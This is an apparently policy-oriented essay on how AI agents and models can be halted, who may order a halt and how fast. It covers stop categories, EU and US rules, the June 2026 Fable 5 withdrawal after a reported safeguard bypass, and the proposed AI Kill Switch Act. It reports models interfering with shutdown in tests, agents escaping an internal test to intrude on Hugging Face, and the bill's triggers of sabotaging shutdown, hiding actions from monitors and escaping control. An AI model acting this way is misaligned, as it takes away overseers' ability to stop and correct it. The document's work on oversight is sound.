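Uncertainty about which fields to log is a weak argument for waiting. The list of data that aircraft must record was also incomplete when it became compulsory, and regulators lengthened it after investigators found what was missing. AI has no body like the NTSB to find such gaps, and Anthropic's agreement with METR is only a partial substitute. A short compulsory list of fields would need an independent investigator who can recommend additions and a regulator who must respond to them.

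After a crash, it is also clear which part of the recording to save. AI agents may cause harm without such a clear signal, and the dispute over lorries shows that choosing a trigger is difficult even for heavy vehicles. Operators could save detailed records around payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, but they also need a continuous record of ordinary steps in case a mistake occurs without setting off any of those triggers.

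Regulation 157 is probably a better model for agent logs than the flight data recorder. It requires cars to record when control passes between a person and the machine, or when the machine overrides the person. An agent's work has similar moments, such as when an employee approves a payment, when one agent delegates a task to another, or when someone tries to stop the agent and it continues.

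## What it means to halt an AI system

An agent may keep working after someone stops it if the stop reached only one of its parts. The model at its core produces only text. Perez explains that when the model writes a request to send an email, the email goes out only if the software around the model carries out the request. An operator can therefore stop the model, the software, the email account or the server, but stopping any one of them leaves something else running.

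### Seven kinds of halt

| Halt | What stops | What continues | Who usually has the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A single payment, deletion or message | The agent, which may retry or find another route | The deployer, or whoever runs the tool |
| Pause the agent | New steps in its task | Its passwords, its sub-agents and requests already sent | The deployer, or the vendor if it hosts the agent |
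| Revoke its credentials | Access to the services that accept them | The program itself, and any access through other accounts | The deployer, or the owner of the service |
| Suspend a user | Everything that user's account does with the model | Other users, and the same person under another account | The vendor or the model's provider |
| Slow the service | Work above a set rate | Harm, at a lower rate | The model's provider, or whoever runs the gateway |
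| Stop the model's output | New instructions from the model | Programs carrying out earlier instructions | The model's provider |
| Shut the model down everywhere | Every copy on the provider's servers | Downloaded copies, and the programs that called the model | The model's provider |

The halts lower in the table affect more people but do not always stop more of the agent's activity. If the laboratory shuts its model down for everyone, the retailer's refund agent can still carry out a payment instruction it received a second earlier. If the retailer cancels the agent's access to the payment service instead, that payment fails and the laboratory's other customers are not affected. Perez points out that cutting the electricity may corrupt the logs. Cutting it also cannot reverse the payments, messages and database changes that the agent has already made elsewhere.

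A narrow halt requires preparation. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, but the company cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's password, the retailer cannot revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. A security specialist in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire. The agent then loses access unless someone renews its credentials, although this achieves little if the renewal is automatic.

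Many companies have apparently not tested any way to halt an AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the software company that ran the survey, had forecast 60%. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a good reason to keep the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reach.

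### The European stop button and MANAGE 2.4

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that overseers can intervene in their operation or interrupt them. Article 14(4)(e) mentions a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers need this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 14(3), the provider can build an oversight measure into the system, where technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. Perez reads the stop-button clause as a duty to build a halt function into the system. However, a provider might argue that written instructions for revoking the system's password are a "similar procedure".

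A safe state is one in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm. The Act does not define the term, as Perez notes, and its meaning is not always obvious. Suppose an employer stops its hiring system at 6 p.m. with 300 applications unread and a midnight deadline. If other software rejects every application that has no score by midnight, the stop causes 300 rejections. A safe state would keep those applications open until a person can read them. Stopping the system also does not undo the rejections it made that afternoon. Article 14(4)(d) covers those separately, by requiring that overseers be able to override or reverse the system's output.

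Under MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should have working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. NIST's companion Playbook, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, explains superseding as bypassing. For the retailer's refund agent, superseding could mean having employees decide refunds while the agent keeps running, disengaging could mean disconnecting it from the payment service, and deactivating could mean switching it off.

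The Playbook covers preparation for a halt and its aftermath more fully than Article 14 does. It recommends setting thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, preparing backups, preserving evidence and deciding in advance when a system may return to use. It also notes that performance outside the intended use, which is the trigger in MANAGE 2.4, does not always increase risk, so the trigger is only a rough guide to when a halt is necessary. NIST is now revising the framework.

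### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers have a more precise vocabulary for stopping. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robots:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to an orderly stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a stop but leaves the power on.

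If a robot arm is holding a pane of glass with suction cups, a category 0 stop may release the suction and drop the pane. A category 1 stop gives the arm time to put the pane down first, while a category 2 stop leaves the arm holding it. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergency shutdown, but category 2 is not.

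The EU's Machinery Regulation makes similar distinctions. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A machine does not need an emergency stop device if the device would not reduce the risk. The regulation also lets certain circuits stay live when a machine is isolated from its power supply, for example to protect information. The equivalent for an AI system would be logging that continues after the agent has stopped.

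### Halting an agent in the middle of a database move

An agent needs access to other systems the way a machine needs electrical power. Suppose the retailer's agent is moving 60,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, 1,000 at a time. It copies each batch into the new database, deletes the originals, and then updates an index that tells the website where to find each customer. The technician halts it during batch 24, after it has copied all 1,000 records but deleted only 400 of the originals.

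| Halt | Records in old database | Records in new database | Customers the website cannot find | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: cut access at once | 36,600 | 24,000 | 400 | Gone |
| Category 1: finish the batch, then cut access | 36,000 | 24,000 | 0 | Gone |
| Category 2: finish the batch, then wait | 36,000 | 24,000 | 0 | Kept |

The immediate stop loses no data, because the 400 records deleted from the old database exist in the new one. But the index still points to the old database, so those customers cannot log in. Another 600 records exist in both databases. The agent has stopped, but the retailer's systems are not in a safe state until someone repairs the index.

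The orderly stop avoids this, provided the agent was doing its job correctly. If the technician halted the agent because it was losing telephone numbers as it copied, finishing the batch would delete another 600 complete originals. In that case, the technician should cut the agent's access at once and carry out a rollback, returning the data to an earlier state. The copies in the new database lack the telephone numbers, so the rollback needs a backup that the agent could not alter. Someone other than the agent should do the repair, since a faulty agent may repeat its mistake.

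Category 2 suits a planned pause, such as waiting for a busy server. The Machinery Regulation requires monitoring of any stop that leaves the power on, so the retailer would similarly have to check that the agent stays paused. A pause is the wrong choice if the agent itself may be the danger, because a paused agent still has its password.

So the best default for this job is an orderly stop with a time limit, after which the agent loses access even if it hasn't finished. This would have been a poor choice for the agent that was deleting two customer records a second, because a one-minute stop would have let it delete about 120 more. A technician can hardly work out which halt to use at two in the morning, so a minimum standard should require the provider to state, for each kind of halt the system supports, what keeps running, what state the system is left in and how to repair it.

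Better design can make even an abrupt stop safe. If the agent updated the index before it deleted the originals, the website could find every customer no matter when the technician cut the access.

### Rollbacks and fallbacks

Halting a system sometimes switches off something that the halted system depends on. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Hand brakes and air brakes together held it in place, and the locomotive supplied the air. That night the locomotive caught fire, and the firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the hand brakes could not hold the train alone, and it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. As Perez recounts, Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure a stopped train.

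An AI system can have the same weakness. Suppose a bank's agent checks payments for fraud, and the bank releases any payment the agent has not objected to within an hour. Halting the agent would let every fraudulent payment through. The bank needs a fallback, another way of providing the service while the agent is off. It could release small payments and hold large ones for employees to check.

Some actions cannot be undone. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot unsend a message and may never recover a payment to a fraudster. Perez proposes delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted data recoverable for a time. Because delays have drawbacks, Perez would confine them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. For most companies, recoverable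 deletion is probably the cheapest of these measures and the easiest to justify.

### Perez's four paradigms

Perez compares stopping AI agents with stopping three older technologies. The simplest is the escalator. The danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and stopping is usually safe, although a sudden stop can throw riders off balance. Another is the process plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release of hazardous material it is meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

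Stopping one train affects others on the line, so stops must be coordinated. When a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, it alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This can fail if nobody answers the passengers. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and noticed little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An AI system that accepts a stop request but acts on it later should at least confirm that it received the request.

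Agentic AI is the fourth paradigm, and it combines the difficulties of the other three. Stopping an agent may require steps in a particular order and action by several companies, each of which controls only part of the system. The agent may also deliberately work around the stop, which a train or chemical reaction cannot do.

Perez's scheme shows why a single red button is the wrong model for many agents, but not every agent belongs in the fourth group. The duplicate-merging agent had one password and one database, so stopping it was almost as simple as stopping an escalator. The database move is closer to a process plant, and a refund agent that delegates to other agents resembles a railway. Perez accepts that real cases can mix the paradigms. How hard an agent is to stop depends largely on its permissions and connections, many of which the deployer chooses. For example, a retailer that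 cannot coordinate a stop across five services could give the agent access to only two.

### Copies, sub-agents and downloaded models

Stopping the server an agent runs on may achieve little if a person or other software restarts the agent elsewhere. Cloud platforms often restart stopped programs automatically because they normally treat a stop as a fault. A lasting halt therefore has to cancel the restart instruction too, or revoke credentials that every copy of the agent needs.

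Sub-agents cause a similar problem. The agent moving the database might have asked another agent to email customers about their new logins, and the emails would continue after the main agent stopped. The Machinery Regulation requires the stop controls of linked machines to be able to halt all related equipment that may be dangerous if left running. Developers can do the same for agents by making each sub-agent's permission depend on its parent agent's permission, so that revoking the main agent's permission revokes them all. A sub-agent that loses contact with its parent should also stop by default.

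Agents can also be connected in ways their developers did not intend. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Perez counts such a channel as another place where a halt could take effect, but an operator has to know about the channel to close it.

Halting is most limited for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can download and run them. A developer can remove the files from its website to stop new downloads there, but it cannot halt copies that other people already have. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Perez notes that this covered only versions of the model under the developer's control. Developers could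 not have fulfilled a broader duty for any model whose weights were already public.

This limit matters less for a retailer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers than for a customer who rents a model, because the retailer can disable the model, the software and the passwords without asking a laboratory. Shutdown is harder when someone who has a copy does not want to stop. Others can then only cut off the services the agent uses, or find its server and persuade or compel the owner to act. A security executive in ITPro points out that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that anyone who wanted to shut it all down would first have to find it.

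Some researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. These could also stop downloaded models, but only on chips with the feature, and whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over ordinary computing. No law in Perez's survey covers processors in operation. A minimum standard for halting should therefore apply to whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model and not hold the developer responsible for copies it cannot halt.

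Halting a widely used model also harms people who have done nothing wrong. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A security executive quoted by ITPro advises companies to reduce the damage by listing the processes that depend on each model and preparing a fallback for the important ones. A second supplier helps only if it doesn't rely on the same laboratory's model. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, during an interruption.

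### Conditions for restarting

Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Agents need the same separation between release and restart, because tasks can queue up and data can change during a halt. In the database example, 600 customer records existed in both databases after the immediate stop. Suppose one of those customers changes their address the next morning. The website saves the change in the old database because the index still points there. If the agent then gets its password back and continues where it stopped, it deletes the updated record and keeps the outdated copy in the new database.

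Aviation has a well-developed way of deciding when a halted system may return. In March 2019, after two crashes, the FAA barred Boeing 737 MAX aircraft from flying in the United States. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before its next flight. The aircraft's return depended on evidence that the risk was gone. Perez observes that the original order set no date for the return and did not require the accident investigations to finish first. This is a sensible precedent for AI agents, since investigators may never establish exactly why an agent made a particular choice.

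Access to Anthropic's two models was restored in a similar way, though no rule required this. The company trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that the government had cited. Access then returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

Since AI laws leave the return to service largely open, a minimum standard could set a few conditions for restarting after a serious halt:

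- The operator has saved the logs, and the versions of the model and software that were running.
- Someone has corrected the fault or removed the permission that made the harm possible, and has tested the change on a copy.
- Someone has repaired any half-finished work and reviewed the tasks waiting in the queue.
- A named person has approved the restart, and the agent begins with limited permissions.

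The second condition does not require a complete explanation of the fault. If the retailer cannot find out why its agent deleted real customers, it can still restart the agent with permission to suggest deletions but not carry them out. The full list would be excessive for small interruptions. When a gate blocks one refund for exceeding the limit, an employee can check that refund while the agent continues with the next customer.

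## Who may order a halt

The ability, the right and the duty to stop a system often belong to different people. The retailer's night-shift technician was able to stop the duplicate-merging agent but had no clear right to. Riders at the Somerville transit station had a stop button and the right to press it, but probably no legal duty to. A government may have the right to order a company to withdraw an AI model, but normally only the company can switch it off.

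### Six candidates

Suppose a hiring system that two hundred employers rent from the same vendor starts rejecting nearly every applicant over fifty. At least six parties could help stop it. The table shows each one's legal position under the EU AI Act once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply.

| Party | Ability to stop it | Right to stop it | Duty under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who oversees it | The controls the vendor supplied | The authority Article 26(2) requires the employer to give | None personally |
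| Employer (deployer) | Can stop using it | Yes, for its own use | Suspend use if there may be a risk, Article 26(5) |
| Vendor (provider) | Can disable it everywhere, if it hosts the system | Depends on its contracts | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, Article 20 |
| Cloud company | Can turn off the servers | Depends on its contracts | None |
| Regulator | None of its own | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall, Article 79 | Evaluate the system if it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk |
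| Court | None of its own | Can give orders to the parties before it | None until someone brings a case |

The employee overseeing a system is usually the first to see that something is wrong. Article 26(2) requires employers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority, so an overseer who must ask a manager before every halt may not have enough authority. Formal authority doesn't remove the fear of blame, because an employee who stops a healthy system causes a visible loss, while one who lets a faulty system run shares the blame with everyone else who did nothing. A minimum standard should let whoever is on duty order a narrow halt, such as pausing one agent, without asking anyone, and should protect them from punishment for a false alarm raised in good faith.

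The employer knows best how a halt would affect its own work, but it can stop only its own use. The other 199 employers go on rejecting older applicants until someone tells them. The vendor can reach all of them at once, but it loses money from a halt and may not know about the fault. OpenAI had the authority to stop its own agents during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face but, according to Perez, did not trace the attack to them until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Perez also found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running.

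A cloud company can stop a system whose owner has disappeared or refuses to act, and Perez proposes giving public authorities an emergency power to order cloud companies to do so. But cloud companies usually know little about what the software on their servers is deciding, and turning off a server can interrupt logging and other programs running on it. Such an order makes sense mainly when nobody closer to the system can or will act.

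Regulators and courts have to order someone who can shut the system down, and they are often slow. In November 2026, CalMatters reports, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. That was four months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Perez concludes that legal institutions can stop a system once the harm is visible. They are much weaker at stopping small harms before they add up, or catastrophes that unfold too quickly for anyone to build a legal record.

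### Duties to stop in Europe and South Korea

Article 26(5) is the closest the EU AI Act comes to a duty to halt. If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using a high-risk system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale. An employer whose hiring system rejected 95 of 100 applicants over fifty but only 60 of 100 younger ones would probably have such a reason, because age discrimination concerns fundamental rights. The employer would not have to prove that the system caused the difference.

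Perez criticises the Act for not saying what evidence a suspension requires or when the system may be used again. The vague threshold is tolerable because the duty covers only the deployer's own use, and an employer that suspends too readily can go back to reading applications by hand. The words "as instructed" are a bigger problem, because an employer that uses the system in a way the vendor warned against could argue that the duty to suspend does not apply, even though such use may well be more dangerous. The duty also will not bind employers before December 2027.

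Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to suspect that an AI system poses a risk must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. Recall includes disabling a system that customers already use. The authority sets the deadline, which can be much shorter than 15 working days but no longer. In 15 working days, a hiring system that screens 300 people a day would process another 4,500. If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market. The evaluation must come before any order, and Article 79 has no separate procedure for emergencies.

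South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which is older than its AI Framework Act, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but Perez notes that this works only when a government agency requests it. If a Korean retailer's agent began deleting customer records overnight, the provision would not help until an agency learned of the problem and requested a shutdown. The weakness of the European duty is that each deployer acts only for itself. A minimum standard needs to have the deployer act first and let the authority extend the halt to everyone else who uses the system.

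### Incidents without a stop

In practice, usually nobody stops the system. Perez kept 1,213 of about 1,400 incidents, and 972 of those had no stop. Only 32 of the other 241, or 13%, ended with a technical stop built into the system.

A stop would have been possible in 632 of the incidents where the system was not stopped. Authority was missing in 506 of them and technology in 126. These figures are less certain than the count of stops because they depend on judging whether a stop was feasible. The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of cases, compared with about 80% on what had stopped the system. Missing authority was still probably the more common problem, though perhaps not by four to one. The two groups would be equal only if 190 of the 506 cases belonged in the technology group and there were no errors in the other direction. Agreement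 between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between two people, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

The database also holds only reported harms. When an employee stops a faulty system within a minute, there is often nothing to report, so the database probably understates how often stops succeed. In most cases involving agents, the technology to stop them was missing, so the share of incidents with this problem should grow as agents become more common. The ratio of 506 to 126 is therefore not a good reason for rules on agents to neglect the means of stopping them.

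Perez also found that stops were more frequent when the system was more autonomous. This may be because people notice a car crash sooner than a slightly unfair score.

### The June 2026 directive

No American AI law lets anyone halt a running system, so the US government used export controls when it wanted two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026.

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyberdefence. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards and that the government learned of their report.

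Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". It gave no details of the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), almost three hours after the deadline. The government had therefore set the deadline by phone, not in the legal order, and Anthropic evidently let it pass. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

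The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access, including those employed by Anthropic. Because it took effect at once and the company could not sort its users by nationality, everyone lost access. Nationality has little to do with whether a model is dangerous, so the government presumably used it as the criterion because it was relying on an export law. Perez reports that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. In an executive order earlier that month, the president had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models.

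In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that this order met none of those conditions. The letter contained no specifics, and officials had described only a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that no leading company could release a new model if such a finding justified a recall.

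Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, and it ran the later tests that support its position. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass. But he thinks Anthropic should still have taken the model down, and that the White House needs the power to demand this if it has a good reason. On that view, officials deserve some deference when they assert an emergency, but somebody must examine their reason afterwards.

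The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after users had gone 19 days without it. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model that same month because the government asked it to. Perez reports that the company complied under protest and that the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements. A government with enough leverage can thus get a company to comply without the legal authority to order it to. Such a request is harder to challenge than an order, because there may be no official decision for a court to review.

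### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a dedicated power six weeks after the directive. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. The details here come from the sponsor's draft of 13 July, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

The bill would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The bill would affect the retailer's agents only through the laboratory's model.

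The revenue test could exclude the newest models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because Anthropic had not yet released it, so the bill, read literally, would not have applied to it in June 2026. The drafters may have meant the combined revenue from all of a company's large models. The Secretary of Homeland Security, whom the bill requires to update the definitions every year, could settle this.

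Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill itself requires no drills. It also excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose kill switch failed in an emergency might avoid a penalty by repairing it afterwards.

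The Secretary could order a halt only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
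- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, for instance by pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, changing its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who activates them, what they shut off and when that is justified. The bill is fairly clear on the first two points but much less clear on the third. Its triggers other than deaths and damage require no harm. For example, a model that concealed one failed step from a monitoring program would meet the definition, and only the requirement that orders be proportionate would protect the company from a shutdown.

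In other ways the triggers are too narrow. The bill would probably not have authorised the June directive. The Amazon researchers had found a way for people to misuse Fable 5, but nobody had shown that the model had hidden anything, escaped control or caused harm.

It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, although lawmakers cited it in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they broke out. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet. The bill would be better if it stated that it covers escapes from tests.

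The company would carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes, Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, for example by inspecting the site. With the weights, investigators can run the model again and study the fault, which they could not do if the company had responded to the order by deleting the model. But the bill contains no rules on logging or retention, so the company may never have recorded the telemetry or may have already erased it.

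If an order arrived on 1 March, the company would have until 3 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This makes sense in an emergency, since a dangerous system could otherwise keep running while the company contested the order. But the order has no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. Only the company may appeal, so a hospital that lost the model behind its triage software could not challenge the order.

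A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, that is more than 14 times what it earns from its models each day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in over $20 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it stop. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

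Congress had not enacted the bill when Perez surveyed the law in October. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's proposal

Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state agencies on 18 September 2026 to work out how to impose a shutdown requirement on AI companies, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, which contained one. The order followed break-ins by AI agents that summer. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives 16 November as the deadline for the agencies' recommendations. Newsom presented them on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their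 models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. This improves on the federal bill, which requires only that they maintain the capability. A demonstration might have revealed before June that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Giving the company the first chance is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In June the White House also tried persuasion before it issued an order, and Anthropic refused because it thought the evidence was poor. A company may refuse because it disputes the danger or because it ignores it, so someone independent has to judge whether the danger is real.

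The agencies propose a system of licensed outside auditors. Today's auditors often depend on the laboratories' goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies. If such an auditor had tested the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and on older models, the government and Anthropic would have had an outside opinion on the point in dispute.

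If a state such as California ordered a halt, companies could probably limit it to users there, since location is easier to check than nationality. But if the danger comes from the model's behaviour, the model could do the same damage from elsewhere. An effective order would therefore have to stop the model for people outside the state, who have no vote there.

The recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can propose bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". The report covers only catastrophic risk, so a law based on it would not help job applicants rejected by a faulty hiring system.

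| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state |
| What justifies it | A reported way around safeguards | A covered incident that has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| What companies must prepare | Nothing | The means to restrict the model or shut it down | Verified shutdown protocols and a demonstration |
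| Status | Lifted on 30 June | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted by October | Recommendations, published in November 2026 |

### Weighing a wrongful halt against no halt

Halting a system on weak evidence is sensible when the halt is cheap and the possible harm is large. A rough rule is:

halt if the chance of harm > cost of the halt ÷ harm the halt would prevent

Suppose that stopping the duplicate-merging agent for the night costs the retailer €400 in delayed work and that restoring each deleted record costs €1. If the agent is faulty, a halt at two o'clock would save about 43,000 records. The halt is therefore worth €400 if the chance of a fault is at least 400/43,000, or just under 1%, so the technician should stop the agent even if they are 98% sure that nothing is wrong.

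A government needs much better evidence to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people than to block only some accounts. If the withdrawal costs €1 billion and the attack it is meant to prevent would cost €5 billion, the chance of the attack has to exceed 20% to justify the withdrawal. If the company could block only the accounts that use the dangerous technique, at a cost of €10 million, the chance would only have to exceed 0.2%. When companies have prepared narrow halts, officials can act sooner and do less damage if they are wrong.

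The rule is easy to abuse, however, because nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. An official who puts the harm at €1 trillion needs only a 0.1% chance of it to justify the same €1 billion withdrawal. A shared scale would at least make such estimates easier to challenge. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for techniques that get around a model's safeguards. It scores how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on what it adds, since weaker models could do the same. But governments should not rely on a scale written only by the companies, because it would determine when officials may act against those companies.

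Another danger is that officials may order a halt for political reasons. After the June directive, administration officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" an executive order on cybersecurity, and the article's headline attributes the shutdown to personality clashes. Poor relations with the White House are not evidence that a company's model is dangerous. They also do not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but outsiders cannot rule that out because the government published neither the directive nor its evidence.

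The Kill Switch Act would make this kind of abuse harder, because the Secretary would have to identify a covered incident, explain the decision to Congress and defend it in court if the company sued. The Act would also exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the material may describe weaknesses that attackers could use, but the public would depend on Congress and the courts to find out whether an order was justified.

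Users outside the United States have even less protection. The June directive was aimed at foreign nationals, who could do little about it. A European regulator can ban a model from its market but cannot make an American company keep one running. A hospital in Munich that depends on an American model therefore has to prepare for a halt that neither it nor its government can contest. It could keep an open-weight model on its own servers for the most important tasks, although that model may be less capable. Dependence on foreign suppliers creates this risk with or without a kill-switch law. A law requiring a reason and, where possible, advance notice would reduce it slightly.

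These objections all concern broad halts by governments. In most of the incidents where Perez found that a halt had been possible, however, nobody had clear authority to order even a narrow one. A minimum standard can fix that without giving the state any new power. For every hour the system runs, the deployer should name someone with the right to halt it. The provider should have a contact who can act at any hour on outside reports that one of its agents is causing harm. If those involved disagree about whose decision it is, the narrowest halt that would contain the harm should go ahead while they settle the matter.

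An order to withdraw a model from everyone should come from a public authority and meet stricter conditions. It could take effect at once, but the authority should have to give the company written reasons, and the order should lapse after ten days unless a court extends it. If this limit had applied in June, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence by the 22nd or let Fable 5 return.

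## How fast a halt must happen

Governments and AI companies have set many deadlines for dealing with a dangerous system, ranging from minutes to days, but few of them apply to halting it.

### Six clocks

Detection, decision and execution make up the response time. Three more clocks matter after the harm has apparently stopped.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system does something harmful | Someone responsible notices |
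| Decision | Someone responsible notices | Someone decides to halt the system |
| Execution | Someone decides to halt it | The harmful actions end |
| Confirmation | The harmful actions seem to have ended | Someone has checked that no copy, sub-agent or queued task is still running |
| Reporting | The company learns of the incident | An authority has the report |
| Review | Someone orders a halt | A court or official upholds or cancels the order |

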